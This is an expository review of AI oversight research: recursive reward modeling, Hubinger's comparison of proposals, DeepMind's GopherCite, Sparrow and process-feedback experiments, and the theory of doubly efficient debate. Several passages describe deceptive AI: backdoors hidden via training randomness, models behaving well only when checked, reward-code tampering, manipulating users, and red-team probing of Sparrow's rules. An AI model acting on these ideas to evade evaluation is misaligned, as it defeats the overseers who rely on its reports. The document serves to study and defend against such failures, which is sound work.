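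An example in Leike's 2022 essay shows how obscure an omission can be. An attacker can plant a hidden backdoor in a machine learning model by controlling only the randomness used to train it. An evaluator who doesn't know about this attack could read training code written by a malicious AI system and miss the flaw, and so might a critic trained by people who didn't know about it. Leike acknowledged that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A malicious agent could look for such a gap, while an ordinary agent would have to come across it during training.

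### Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, assessed recursive reward modeling alongside methods such as amplification and debate. He was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He asked four questions about each proposal:

- Outer alignment: would people want an AI system that really pursued the training objective?
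- Inner alignment: will training produce a system that pursues that objective?
- Training competitiveness: could a developer with a reasonable lead afford the method without losing that lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI?

Hubinger analyzed his own version of the method, in which one model serves as every agent. He added a safeguard called relaxed adversarial training. A person uses the current model to help estimate how likely that model is to deceive people or cause a catastrophe, and training lowers that estimate while increasing the reward. The 2018 paper had let the user decide whether to give feedback on an agent's reasoning.

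Hubinger called outer alignment "a very open question". He assessed it by considering what each method would produce if training were perfect. Amplification by imitation would produce something equivalent to a vast tree of people consulting one another, and the tree's behavior would depend on what those people do. Recursive reward modeling would produce a tree of people and models, with each model trained to maximize a reward learned from the level below. Some of these models might be deceptive, so he found it hard to say what the whole tree would do.

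Inner alignment depends mostly on the added safeguard. The overseer needs a condition that rules out deception and is simple enough to check. One candidate is myopia, because a model that ignores the later consequences of its output has no reason to deceive for future gain. But recursive reward modeling rewards agents for results that appear many steps later, so the overseer may be unable to require myopia at every step. The overseer could instead check that the model treats each training episode separately, but Hubinger thought this could be much harder.

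Recursive reward modeling did better on competitiveness, since people only have to judge results, whereas imitation requires them to demonstrate the task. Agents can also learn long-term strategies and come up with ideas no person would have had. Hubinger considered both abilities potentially dangerous. Models that valued the final output differently might even compete for control of the tree.

Hubinger's analysis suggests that the long-term rewards Leike and his co-authors preferred to myopic training make an agent harder to check for deception.

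Hubinger considered debate theoretically more powerful than recursive reward modeling. With cross-examination, in which a debater can question earlier versions of its opponent, debate reaches NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. He credited recursive reward modeling only with NP. Leike and Christiano both argued that each added level goes beyond NP, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Hubinger thought the difference might hardly matter in practice, because no real model argues perfectly.

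### Leike's case for pessimism

The Future of Life Institute asked Leike in its 2019 interview how recursive reward modeling might fall short. He said it addresses only the problem of giving an agent the right goal. Developers also have to make the agent reliable in new situations and find evidence that it is safe. More basically, the recursive approach can't work if a single level of reward modeling doesn't.

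The interviewer also asked about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the training objective. Leike called them an open question and said he wanted to see a demonstration of one arising unexpectedly in training. This left Hubinger's question about inner alignment unanswered.

Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, according to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). In his 2022 essay, he argued that developers could detect a wrong goal while a system is in use and retrain the system. To do this, they would need to notice when circumstances change, have a reward function they can trust in the new situation, and prevent unacceptable mistakes until the retraining takes effect.

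Leike warned that the system's own actions might change its circumstances faster than developers could update the reward model, which is close to Dai's concern in 2018. Leike's solution also works only if a wrong goal shows up in the system's behavior, but a deceptive model could behave well whenever someone is checking.

He wrote that his team had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of inner misalignment in its language models. The evidence since then is less reassuring. For example, DeepMind's 2025 safety plan cites models tampering with their reward code.

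### A smaller goal in 2022

By 2022, Leike had scaled back the aims of the 2018 proposal. He wrote that recursive reward modeling "won't scale indefinitely" but only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do much of the alignment research. He also considered extra cost less important, because a system used for this research wouldn't have to compete in a market with less aligned ones.

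OpenAI's experiments had made him more optimistic about AI help with evaluation. In one, people who read a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone, although the task wasn't hard for them and the model wasn't better than a person. But finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better verdicts, and his later experiments with faulty code were inconclusive about whether it improves them.

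Leike also considered a case in which helpers would not be enough. An AI system might predict biological processes well enough to design a drug but be unable to explain why it works. Even with an equally capable helper, people couldn't tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and those trials would miss side effects that took years to appear. When a system can't justify its work, Leike proposed having the helper point out the missing evidence and rejecting the work. This is safer but discards good work, and he acknowledged that the loss could be substantial.

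The smaller goal depends on research being easier to evaluate than to do. Leike's evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where separate committees reviewed the same papers. A typical paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because conferences reject most papers. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that both committees were right.

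The difficulty is greater for conceptual research, which has few experiments to settle disagreements. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that having people think about such work is a comparatively weak way to evaluate it. Leike had the same doubt in 2019 about an AI-written book on moral philosophy. The essay suggests automating experimental alignment research first and using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research.

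## Human feedback on language models: GopherCite, Sparrow and feedback on reasoning steps

The 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues was about agents that act in an environment, and most of its evidence came from Atari games. By 2021, language models, which only produce text, were improving rapidly. DeepMind's safety researchers turned to them and in 2022 published three experiments in training them on human judgments. The models used are now obsolete, and developers have since changed many of the methods.

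### The case for language agents

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) focused on language agents, whose only action is to produce text. Most earlier alignment research had assumed a "delegate agent" that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, as a cleaning robot does.

DeepMind's researchers had several reasons for studying language agents. Models such as GPT-3 had improved so quickly that capable language agents might arrive earlier than expected, and companies can release software faster than robots. An agent that can only write also has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings, so it seemed easier to keep safe. Finally, it could explain itself in ordinary language, although training would have to reward true explanations.

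Kenton and his co-authors disputed the view that a system limited to text can do little harm. One of their main concerns was deception, which they defined by three conditions:

1. A person picks up a signal from the agent, or the agent withholds one.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the agent and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X is true.
3. X is false.

The benefit to the agent can simply be a higher reward in training, so this definition of deception doesn't depend on what the agent intends. A false statement that gains the agent nothing counts as an error rather than deception. Human feedback can encourage deception in this sense whenever a rater believes a false answer.

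Kenton and colleagues hoped debate would make lies easier to expose, but thought debaters might need to look up information and cite evidence. They noted that researchers had tested debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling only in toy settings. A year later, DeepMind had a language model that cited evidence but didn't yet debate.

### GopherCite and its quotations

A rater who doesn't know the answer to a question has to research it or guess. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained a model called GopherCite to do part of this research by giving an answer along with a passage copied word for word from a web page. The rater then only has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the answer.

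GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, answers a question in four steps:

1. The system sends the question to Google Search unchanged and retrieves the top pages.
2. The model reads as much of a page as fits in its input, then writes an answer, the page's title and a quotation. While it writes the quotation, the software allows only text that appears on the page.
3. The model repeats this up to 64 times, using different pages.
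4. A reward model scores the results, and the system shows the user the best one.

For training, paid raters compared pairs of answers. They judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether its quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. They then chose the better answer. The reward model learned from about 33,000 such pairs. Both the raters and the model were given the quotation without the rest of the page, so neither could detect when a quotation was misleading out of context.

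Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on small subsets of two datasets. Natural Questions contains factual questions from Google users, and ELI5 contains requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported.

| Version | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
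| First answer after imitating good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| First answer after reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best version, with the reward model choosing among many answers | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Best version, declining about 30% of questions | about 90% | about 80% |

Human-written answers with quotations from Wikipedia scored 83.5% on Natural Questions. Most of GopherCite's improvement came from using a reward model to choose among many answers. On Natural Questions, the best version was trained without reinforcement learning, possibly because such training makes a model's answers less varied and gives the reward model fewer distinct answers to choose from.

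GopherCite replies "I don't know" whenever its best answer's reward score falls below a fixed threshold. The rounded figures imply that declining 30 out of 100 questions from Natural Questions avoids about 13 bad answers but loses about 17 good ones. Declining 30 out of 100 from ELI5 avoids about 19 bad answers and loses about 11 good ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer.

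A web page can support a false answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. They rated only 22.2% as both true and informative when comparing them with reference answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The requirement to quote favored this false answer because a correct one would have been hard to support, since few pages deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

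A model can also cherry-pick quotations, and some true claims have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president has been an AI researcher, for example, a model would need to give every president's occupations. Menick and colleagues suggested debate for such cases, since the claim would stand if an opponent couldn't name a counterexample. They mentioned recursive reward modeling only as a possible way to help people judge unreliable sources.

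GopherCite couldn't handle follow-up questions, but within six months DeepMind had applied the same method to a chatbot, Sparrow. GopherCite ran one search, using the user's question, and quoted a single passage. Chatbots with web access now often run several searches and cite several pages.

### Sparrow's separate rules

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built Sparrow on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. To help raters, they kept the search evidence and also began asking about individual rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice," rather than whether a reply was harmful in general. Sparrow had 23 rules.

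Sparrow's raters did two jobs. In the first, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several replies, some of which included search evidence. In the second, called adversarial probing, each rater received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and reported whether it had.

The two jobs produced data for two reward models. The preference model scores replies to predict which one raters would choose. The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule in a conversation. DeepMind used both in reinforcement learning, because training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules.

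Separate rules made the judgments more consistent. Glaese and colleagues measured agreement between raters on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.53 when raters judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged a single general rule against harm. A rule model that considered one rule at a time also detected violations better than a general classifier, even with half as much training data.

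A list of rules, like Leike's list for judging chip designs, can be incomplete. The general rule helped to find such gaps. When raters probed it, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

When answering a user, Sparrow wrote four replies without evidence and four with it, then chose the reply with the highest combined score:

exp(P) / (exp(P) + exp(P_avg)) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

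P is the reply's preference score and P_avg is the average preference score. The first part estimates how likely raters are to prefer this reply to an average one, and has the same form as the formula from the 2017 preference experiments. Each r is the estimated probability that the reply follows one of the n rules, and the second part is a kind of average of these probabilities.

The rules therefore work as penalties, which a reply can outweigh if raters like it enough. Suppose a reply has only a 1% chance of following one of 23 rules and is certain to follow the others. The rule part of its score is still about 0.82. If raters have a 70% chance of preferring this reply to an average one, multiplying this by 0.82 gives a total of about 0.57. An average reply that follows every rule gets only 0.50, so it ranks lower. The 2018 proposal had also considered side-constraints, which would block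 the first reply.

When Sparrow gave evidence for its answer to a factual question, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Raters who tried to make it break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Harder attacks were probably possible, since paid raters made these attempts during ordinary rating work.

Sparrow's 78% can't be compared directly with GopherCite's scores because the questions were different. On the same ELI5 questions, 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's were plausible and supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters still preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time.

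Sparrow remained weak on several rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being. Sparrow also often found convincing web pages that supported replies it shouldn't have given.

Even careful raters who judge one conversation at a time can't see problems that appear only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot might never insult women scientists but rarely mention them when asked about notable scientists. In one test of stereotypes, reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias score on ambiguous questions from 0.05 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias.

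Google launched a different chatbot, Bard, in 2023 and later renamed it Gemini. Developers now use language models to check many outputs against written rules, a task that paid human raters did for Sparrow.

### Feedback on answers and on reasoning steps

GopherCite and Sparrow helped raters judge a finished answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked whether it is better to judge the reasoning that leads to the answer. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, using a 70-billion-parameter model that wrote out its solutions step by step.

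DeepMind's researchers measured two error rates. The final-answer error is the share of problems answered incorrectly. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of his three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. A model correctly answered 12, but wrote in one step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

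The simplest outcome-based method started from five worked examples. The model wrote many solutions to each problem, and training reinforced those with the right final answer. The simplest process-based method trained the model to imitate solutions written by people.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right, and a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are right. For the process model, people marked the first serious mistake in 1,560 solutions.

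Each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Correct final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
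| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model, no imitation | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have similar final-answer error rates, but the model trained only on final answers reasoned incorrectly much more often. Outcome feedback is more efficient when only the answer matters, because it requires a few characters of human-written text per problem instead of a full solution. But a student who wants to learn how to solve the problem needs the better reasoning.

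The outcome reward model learned only from final answers, but its predictions matched people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, more often than they matched its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warned that the result might not hold outside mathematics. Wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer in mathematics, but in other fields a bad step can help, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

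The smallest differences in the table mean little. The reasoning error of 3.4% is an average over raters. It would be 0% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if it counted when either did.

The raters who marked mistakes could see a correct solution. That made their labels more reliable, but the experiment therefore doesn't show whether people can judge steps when nobody knows the answer. Feedback on steps requires people to understand them. A chip designer can measure how much power a finished layout uses without understanding how an AI system arrived at it, but judging each step would take detailed expertise. The 2018 proposal favored judging outcomes for much the same reason.

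Uesato and colleagues nevertheless saw a safety advantage in judging individual steps. An assistant that maximizes users' total satisfaction might steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, later changes in their preferences don't increase the reward for that action, so training doesn't encourage the assistant to cause those changes. DeepMind developed this idea further in MONA.

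For mathematics, developers have mostly favored feedback on final answers over feedback on reasoning steps. They train many current reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. GSM8K has become too easy to distinguish the best of these models.

### Whether anyone tested the recursion

None of DeepMind's three experiments followed the 2018 paper's proposal to use a trained assistant to evaluate another agent. GopherCite and Sparrow helped raters by supplying evidence for their own answers, but training rewarded each model when its evidence persuaded the raters. Raters in the mathematics experiment had a correct solution for comparison but no AI help.

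Glaese and colleagues wrote that their methods covered only harms that raters could detect without much help. They chose dialogue partly to prepare for AI-assisted supervision, because a rater and an assistant could discuss whether a reply was good. They illustrated this with a discussion among themselves, in which one researcher misjudged a Sparrow reply, a second corrected the mistake and a third found a flaw that both had missed. DeepMind's studies of AI-assisted raters began in 2024.

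OpenAI came closer to recursive reward modeling in 2021, after Leike had moved there. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize short passages of novels. People then used those summaries to judge summaries of longer sections without reading the book, and so on up to the whole book. Wu and colleagues considered this a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are meant to help people evaluate the higher-level ones. Just over 5% of the best model's book summaries scored 6 out of 7, but its summaries were much worse than human ones on average. Mistakes in lower-level summaries carried over into higher-level ones, and training on all levels worked no better than training on the lowest two.

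## Doubly efficient debate, the 2023 theory

The GopherCite researchers had suggested debate for claims that no short quotation can support. But the 2018 theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which no language model has. In November 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at DeepMind, published a version of the theory in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem directly.

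Debate rules designed for debaters with unlimited computing power can require the honest side to try every possible solution in order to win. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible solutions, which would take about 40 trillion years to check at a billion per second. A real model defending the true answer could not finish this search, so it could lose to a dishonest opponent.

In conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that the theory should also account for the fact that people's judgments vary and cost money. They also listed the requirement that an honest debater be able to beat a dishonest one that has far more computing power.

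The amount of human judgment a debate requires matters most when a small part of a long document can do great harm. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about the theory, gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't notice. In a debate about a law drafted by a language model, an opponent as skilled as Moses would look for the dangerous phrases, and people would judge only those.

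### Two provers, a verifier and an oracle

Complexity theorists call the debaters provers and the judge a verifier. Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. The verifier applies fixed rules to their messages and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no.

Solving the problem takes some mechanical steps, such as adding two numbers, and some human judgments, such as deciding whether a clause is clear. The theory represents human judgment by an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no in one step. A program M, which could be a list of instructions in ordinary language, calls the oracle whenever a step requires human judgment. In this theory, the correct answer is what M would output if someone carried out every step and asked a person every question. Alice and Bob disagree about what that output would be.

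All three participants can consult the oracle. In practice, a real person answers the verifier's queries, while the debating models predict what a person would answer, so only the verifier's queries take up human time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't assume that the debaters report their predictions honestly.

Three quantities describe a debate protocol:

- P_time, the computing time the honest debater needs.
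- V_time, the computing time the verifier needs.
- q, the number of times the verifier consults the oracle.

A protocol also has to favor the truth. Here x is the question, c is a number above ½, and s is a number below ½.

- **Completeness:** if the correct answer is yes and Alice follows the protocol, then P(verifier outputs 1 on x) ≥ c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the correct answer is no and Bob follows the protocol, then P(verifier outputs 1 on x) ≤ s, whatever Alice does.

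If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the protocols achieve c = 1 and s = 0, so the honest side always wins.

The limit P_time applies only to the honest debater. The dishonest debater must lose even with unlimited computing time. This makes the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie provable for a particular protocol.

A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater finishes in polynomial time and the verifier's time grows at most in proportion to the length of the problem and of a single oracle question. Ideally, the number of questions the verifier asks the oracle, q, stays the same however long the computation is.

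In training, two copies of a model would play this game against each other, and people would answer only the verifier's queries. Once the model was in use, the debate would continue without people, and users would trust Alice's output unless Bob objected. Under the 2018 proposal, by contrast, developers could drop the debate after training.

### Why one prover isn't enough

Complexity theory already had strong results about weak verifiers. According to the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Under the PCP theorem, a verifier can test a specially encoded proof by reading just three randomly chosen bits.

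Both theorems require a precise mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgment. In the 1990s, complexity theorists showed that neither theorem holds in general once the computation can query a black box.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain the difficulty with computations whose result depends on every oracle answer. Suppose a program asks a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. A dishonest prover can reverse the result by lying about one answer. The verifier can't detect the lie from the other answers, because the oracle is a black box and its answers need not follow any pattern. If the verifier checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers, it has a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

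A second prover solves this problem by naming the false answer, which the verifier can check with a single query. The verifier doesn't have to trust the second prover either, since the same query would reveal a false accusation.

### Checking one step of the record

The simplest protocol in the 2023 paper has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a full record of running M, including the answer she predicts for each oracle question.
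2. Bob points to a line that he claims is wrong and to the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The verifier reads only those lines and checks whether the disputed one follows from them, consulting the oracle at most once. If it does, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob wins.

If Alice's final answer is false, her record must contain a first wrong line. Every line before it is correct, so the wrong line can't follow from the lines it depends on. An honest Bob finds it by running M himself and comparing the result with Alice's record. If her record is correct, every line passes and Bob has no error to point to.

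Suppose, with invented numbers, that M takes a million steps to check a contract and that 200,000 of these steps require a human judgment. Alice claims at line 612,407 of her record that a reader would find a certain clause clear. Bob disputes this, and one person reads the clause and decides the debate. Without debate, a client would need all 200,000 human judgments to get the same assurance.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this as debate with cross-examination, in which the participants can question copies of the debaters that don't communicate with each other. The verifier can also read selected parts of the record. Without these rules, the verifier would have to read everything the debaters write, which would be too much at a million lines.

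Theorem 5.1 covers debate without cross-examination. If M solves a problem in T steps using S units of memory, there is a protocol in which the honest side always wins, with

P_time = O(T log T), V_time = O(S log T), q = O(1).

The O notation describes how fast a quantity grows and ignores constant factors, so O(1) means a fixed number however long the computation is. This protocol repeatedly halves the computation, much as the prime-counting debate halved a range of numbers:

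1. Alice describes the complete state of M halfway through, including everything in its memory.
2. Bob chooses the half of the computation in which he claims the error lies.
3. They repeat this on the chosen half until a single step is left.
4. The verifier checks that every state Alice gave has a valid form and that the last step is correct.

A million-step computation takes 20 rounds. Alice first describes the state after 500,000 steps, then the state a quarter or three quarters of the way through. If each state fills 5,000 characters, the verifier handles about 100,000 characters and asks a person at most one question. A computation twice as long would take only one more round.

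The honest debaters run M about once, and the factor log T, here 20, accounts for keeping track of the current position in memory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that these results for a fixed oracle are close to classical ones in complexity theory. A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), shows that the number of bits of a debate the judge has to read needs to grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

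### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. The 2023 theory models this as picking a random person and asking for their judgment, so each oracle answer is like the toss of a weighted coin.

This breaks the simple protocol. Suppose 60% of people would say that a certain study is flawed. Alice could record either "flawed" or "not flawed" without making a mistake. She could choose whichever answer helped her at every such step, and Bob would have no wrong line to point to.

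The new protocol makes Alice state a probability and takes the choice of answer away from her. For each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the answer is yes.
2. Separate copies of the two debaters each pick a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's choice.
3. The protocol adds the two numbers and drops the whole-number part. If the result is at most p, the record says yes. Otherwise it says no.
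4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong.

If the copies pick 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. With p = 0.75, the recorded answer is yes. The result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as either number is truly random, so one honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair.

If Bob stops the debate, the verifier asks many people the disputed question. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to p, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry in the record determines the outcome.

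Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives the model a plan to collect the relevant studies, exclude those with clearly flawed methods, and analyze the rest. Alice excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them see the flaw.

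### The stability condition

Alice can still cheat by amounts too small for the verifier to detect. If she shifts each of a million probabilities slightly in her favor, the shifts can add up to a large change in the final result. The theorem therefore covers only computations that aren't too sensitive to such shifts.

Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz if, for every input, switching from O to O′ changes the probability that M outputs yes by less than

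K × (the largest change in the probability of a yes to any one question).

If K = 2 and no probability is off by more than 1 percentage point, the final probability moves by less than 2 points.

The average of many people's answers is stable in this sense, because small errors in the individual probabilities cause only a small error in the average. Whether the number of yes answers is odd or even isn't stable, since one changed answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a result is almost meaningless when the answers are uncertain.

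Under Theorem 6.2, if a K-Lipschitz computation gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, the honest side wins the debate at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Taking the majority verdict over repeated debates makes the result more reliable. With 101 independent debates, for example, it would be right about 98% of the time.

The table compares the protocols, with l for the length of a single oracle question.

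| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, fixed answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
| Full record, fixed answers | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) |
| Stated probabilities, varying answers | O(K² T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

The number of human judgments in the last row depends on K but not on T. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T, so debate saves no human judgments. It saves them on long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

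### The size of the constant

The O notation hides a very large number. In the published protocol, the verifier settles an objection by collecting

192 × d² × ln 100 judgments, where d is 150K rounded up.

For K = 1, this is about 20 million judgments of a single question. The verifier needs so many because the share who say yes must be within 1/(4d), or about 0.17 percentage points, of Alice's probability. In the caffeine example, Alice would lose if 74.5% of people saw a flaw instead of 75%.

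Asking people every question in a million-step computation would take at most a million judgments. With these constants, settling one objection would take about 20 million. The theorem still shows that this number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, and a better proof might reduce it. A developer could also ask far fewer people, but would lose the guarantee.

Some stable computations may also not need a second debater. Chen and colleagues designed single-prover protocols for computations whose output stays the same when a small share ε of the oracle answers changes. A dishonest prover has to lie about more than that share to change the result, so spot checks can catch it. In one protocol, the number of oracle queries grows in proportion to 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates changes to 1% of the answers needs on the order of a hundred queries. This protocol guards only against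 provers with limited computing power.

This condition differs from the Lipschitz condition, which limits the effect of small shifts in many answers at once, but both exclude the odd-or-even count. Debate therefore has its clearest advantage where one hidden lie changes the result of a computation, but people's answers are predictable enough for one person to expose the lie.

### Letting the model propose the solution

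In the caffeine example, the researcher supplied the plan. The 2023 paper extends both protocols, the full-record one and the one for varying answers, to problems where the model proposes the solution. In the extended version, the researcher asks only whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice writes a plan, justifies each part of it and carries it out. The program M now has two instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then execute the plan. Alice and Bob debate the result of M as before.

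These problems resemble those in NP, but checking a solution can require a great many human judgments, and debate reduces that number. If no valid solution exists, an honest Bob can always defeat any proposal Alice makes when the oracle is fixed, and can do so at least 60% of the time when it varies.

The efficiency guarantee applies only once Alice has a solution, so it doesn't cover the work of finding one. Winning the debate shows only that the proposal passes M's checks. If the researcher's instructions don't include checking whether a better plan exists, Bob gains nothing by describing one. As in recursive reward modeling, the user can still leave out something important.

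Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe their protocols as a type of process-based feedback, because the verifier judges a step of the reasoning as well as the answer. Raters in the 2022 math experiments had to find the first mistake themselves. In a debate, Bob does this search, so the person only has to judge the step he picks.

### A proof that a computer can check

Irving also wrote the proof of Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, his announcement on a forum for Lean users, Irving (2023) called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step". He mainly wanted to learn Lean 4, though he hoped to reuse the code for later results.

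The computer-checked version differs slightly from the one in the paper. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, it proves that the protocol gives the right verdict but doesn't cover memory use, and it counts only oracle queries toward computing time. It also takes random numbers from outside the debate, so it doesn't verify the part where copies of the debaters produce them. Some constants also differ, and the paper recommends trusting the Lean constants when in doubt.

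This check makes a mistake in the mathematics very unlikely. It can't show whether the oracle is a good model of human judgment or whether real language models would play the game as the theorem requires.

### Mistakes in human judgment

The theory treats whatever people answer as correct. It allows for random disagreement between people, but not for mistakes they share. Suppose people misjudge one question in 10,000. Alice's record of the contract, with its 200,000 human judgments, would contain about 20 such questions. A dishonest Bob would need only one of them to defeat a correct record. Repeating the debate wouldn't help, because he could choose the same question every time.

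The protocol's efficiency makes this problem worse, because the verdict can depend on a single judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed such systematic errors as a topic for future work. One open question is whether debate can still work if the oracle is wrong about a limited set of questions, or about questions chosen at random.

The debaters also have to predict people's judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be too much to expect. In the proof for the varying-answers protocol with K = 1, an honest Alice estimates each probability to within about 0.08 percentage points. The paper leaves open whether less accurate predictions would be enough.

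### Whether training finds the honest strategy

The theorems show that the honest side has a winning strategy it can carry out in a reasonable time, but not that training will find that strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are explicit about this in the 2024 conference version, where they expect a model that argues honestly for the correct answer "if training succeeds".

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. The objection about equal abilities doesn't quite apply to the 2023 theorems, which allow the dishonest side unlimited computing power. The theorems do require the honest side to be able to run the whole computation and notice every error. A poorly trained Bob might miss the wrong line, and Alice would then be rewarded for a false answer. Bob's failures matter even more once the model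 is in use, because no person checks an answer he accepts.

The objection about truthfulness is also partly about training. The protocol makes truth the better strategy for the side with the correct answer, so it doesn't need to assume that a model is truthful by nature. But a model learns this strategy only if it plays the game well enough to win by being honest.

The size of the game makes learning difficult. A message of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, including nonsensical ones. Chen, Foster and Hazan (2023) point out that existing algorithms for learning repeated games need computing time that grows polynomially with the number of possible actions, which can be far too much for games played in language. They propose an algorithm that queries an oracle representing an AI agent. Its regret, a measure of how much a player loses by not using a better strategy,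 grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions. This makes efficient learning more plausible in theory, but it doesn't show that the usual ways of training language models produce honest debaters.

### Reasoning that people can't follow

The most restrictive assumption is that Alice can write out her reasoning in steps that people could check. People never have to read all the steps, but they must be able to judge any step Bob points to. A model may instead recognize the right answer from patterns in an enormous amount of training data, without any such steps.

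*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* replies with the extended Church-Turing thesis, the view that a simple standard computer can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the model's reasoning are both computations, so it shouldn't be impossible to translate one into steps of the other.

This reply leaves two difficulties. One is that the translation has to show that the answer is right, not just how the model produced it. Alice could list every multiplication inside her neural network, and a person could check any one of them, but the list would prove only that the network gave this answer.

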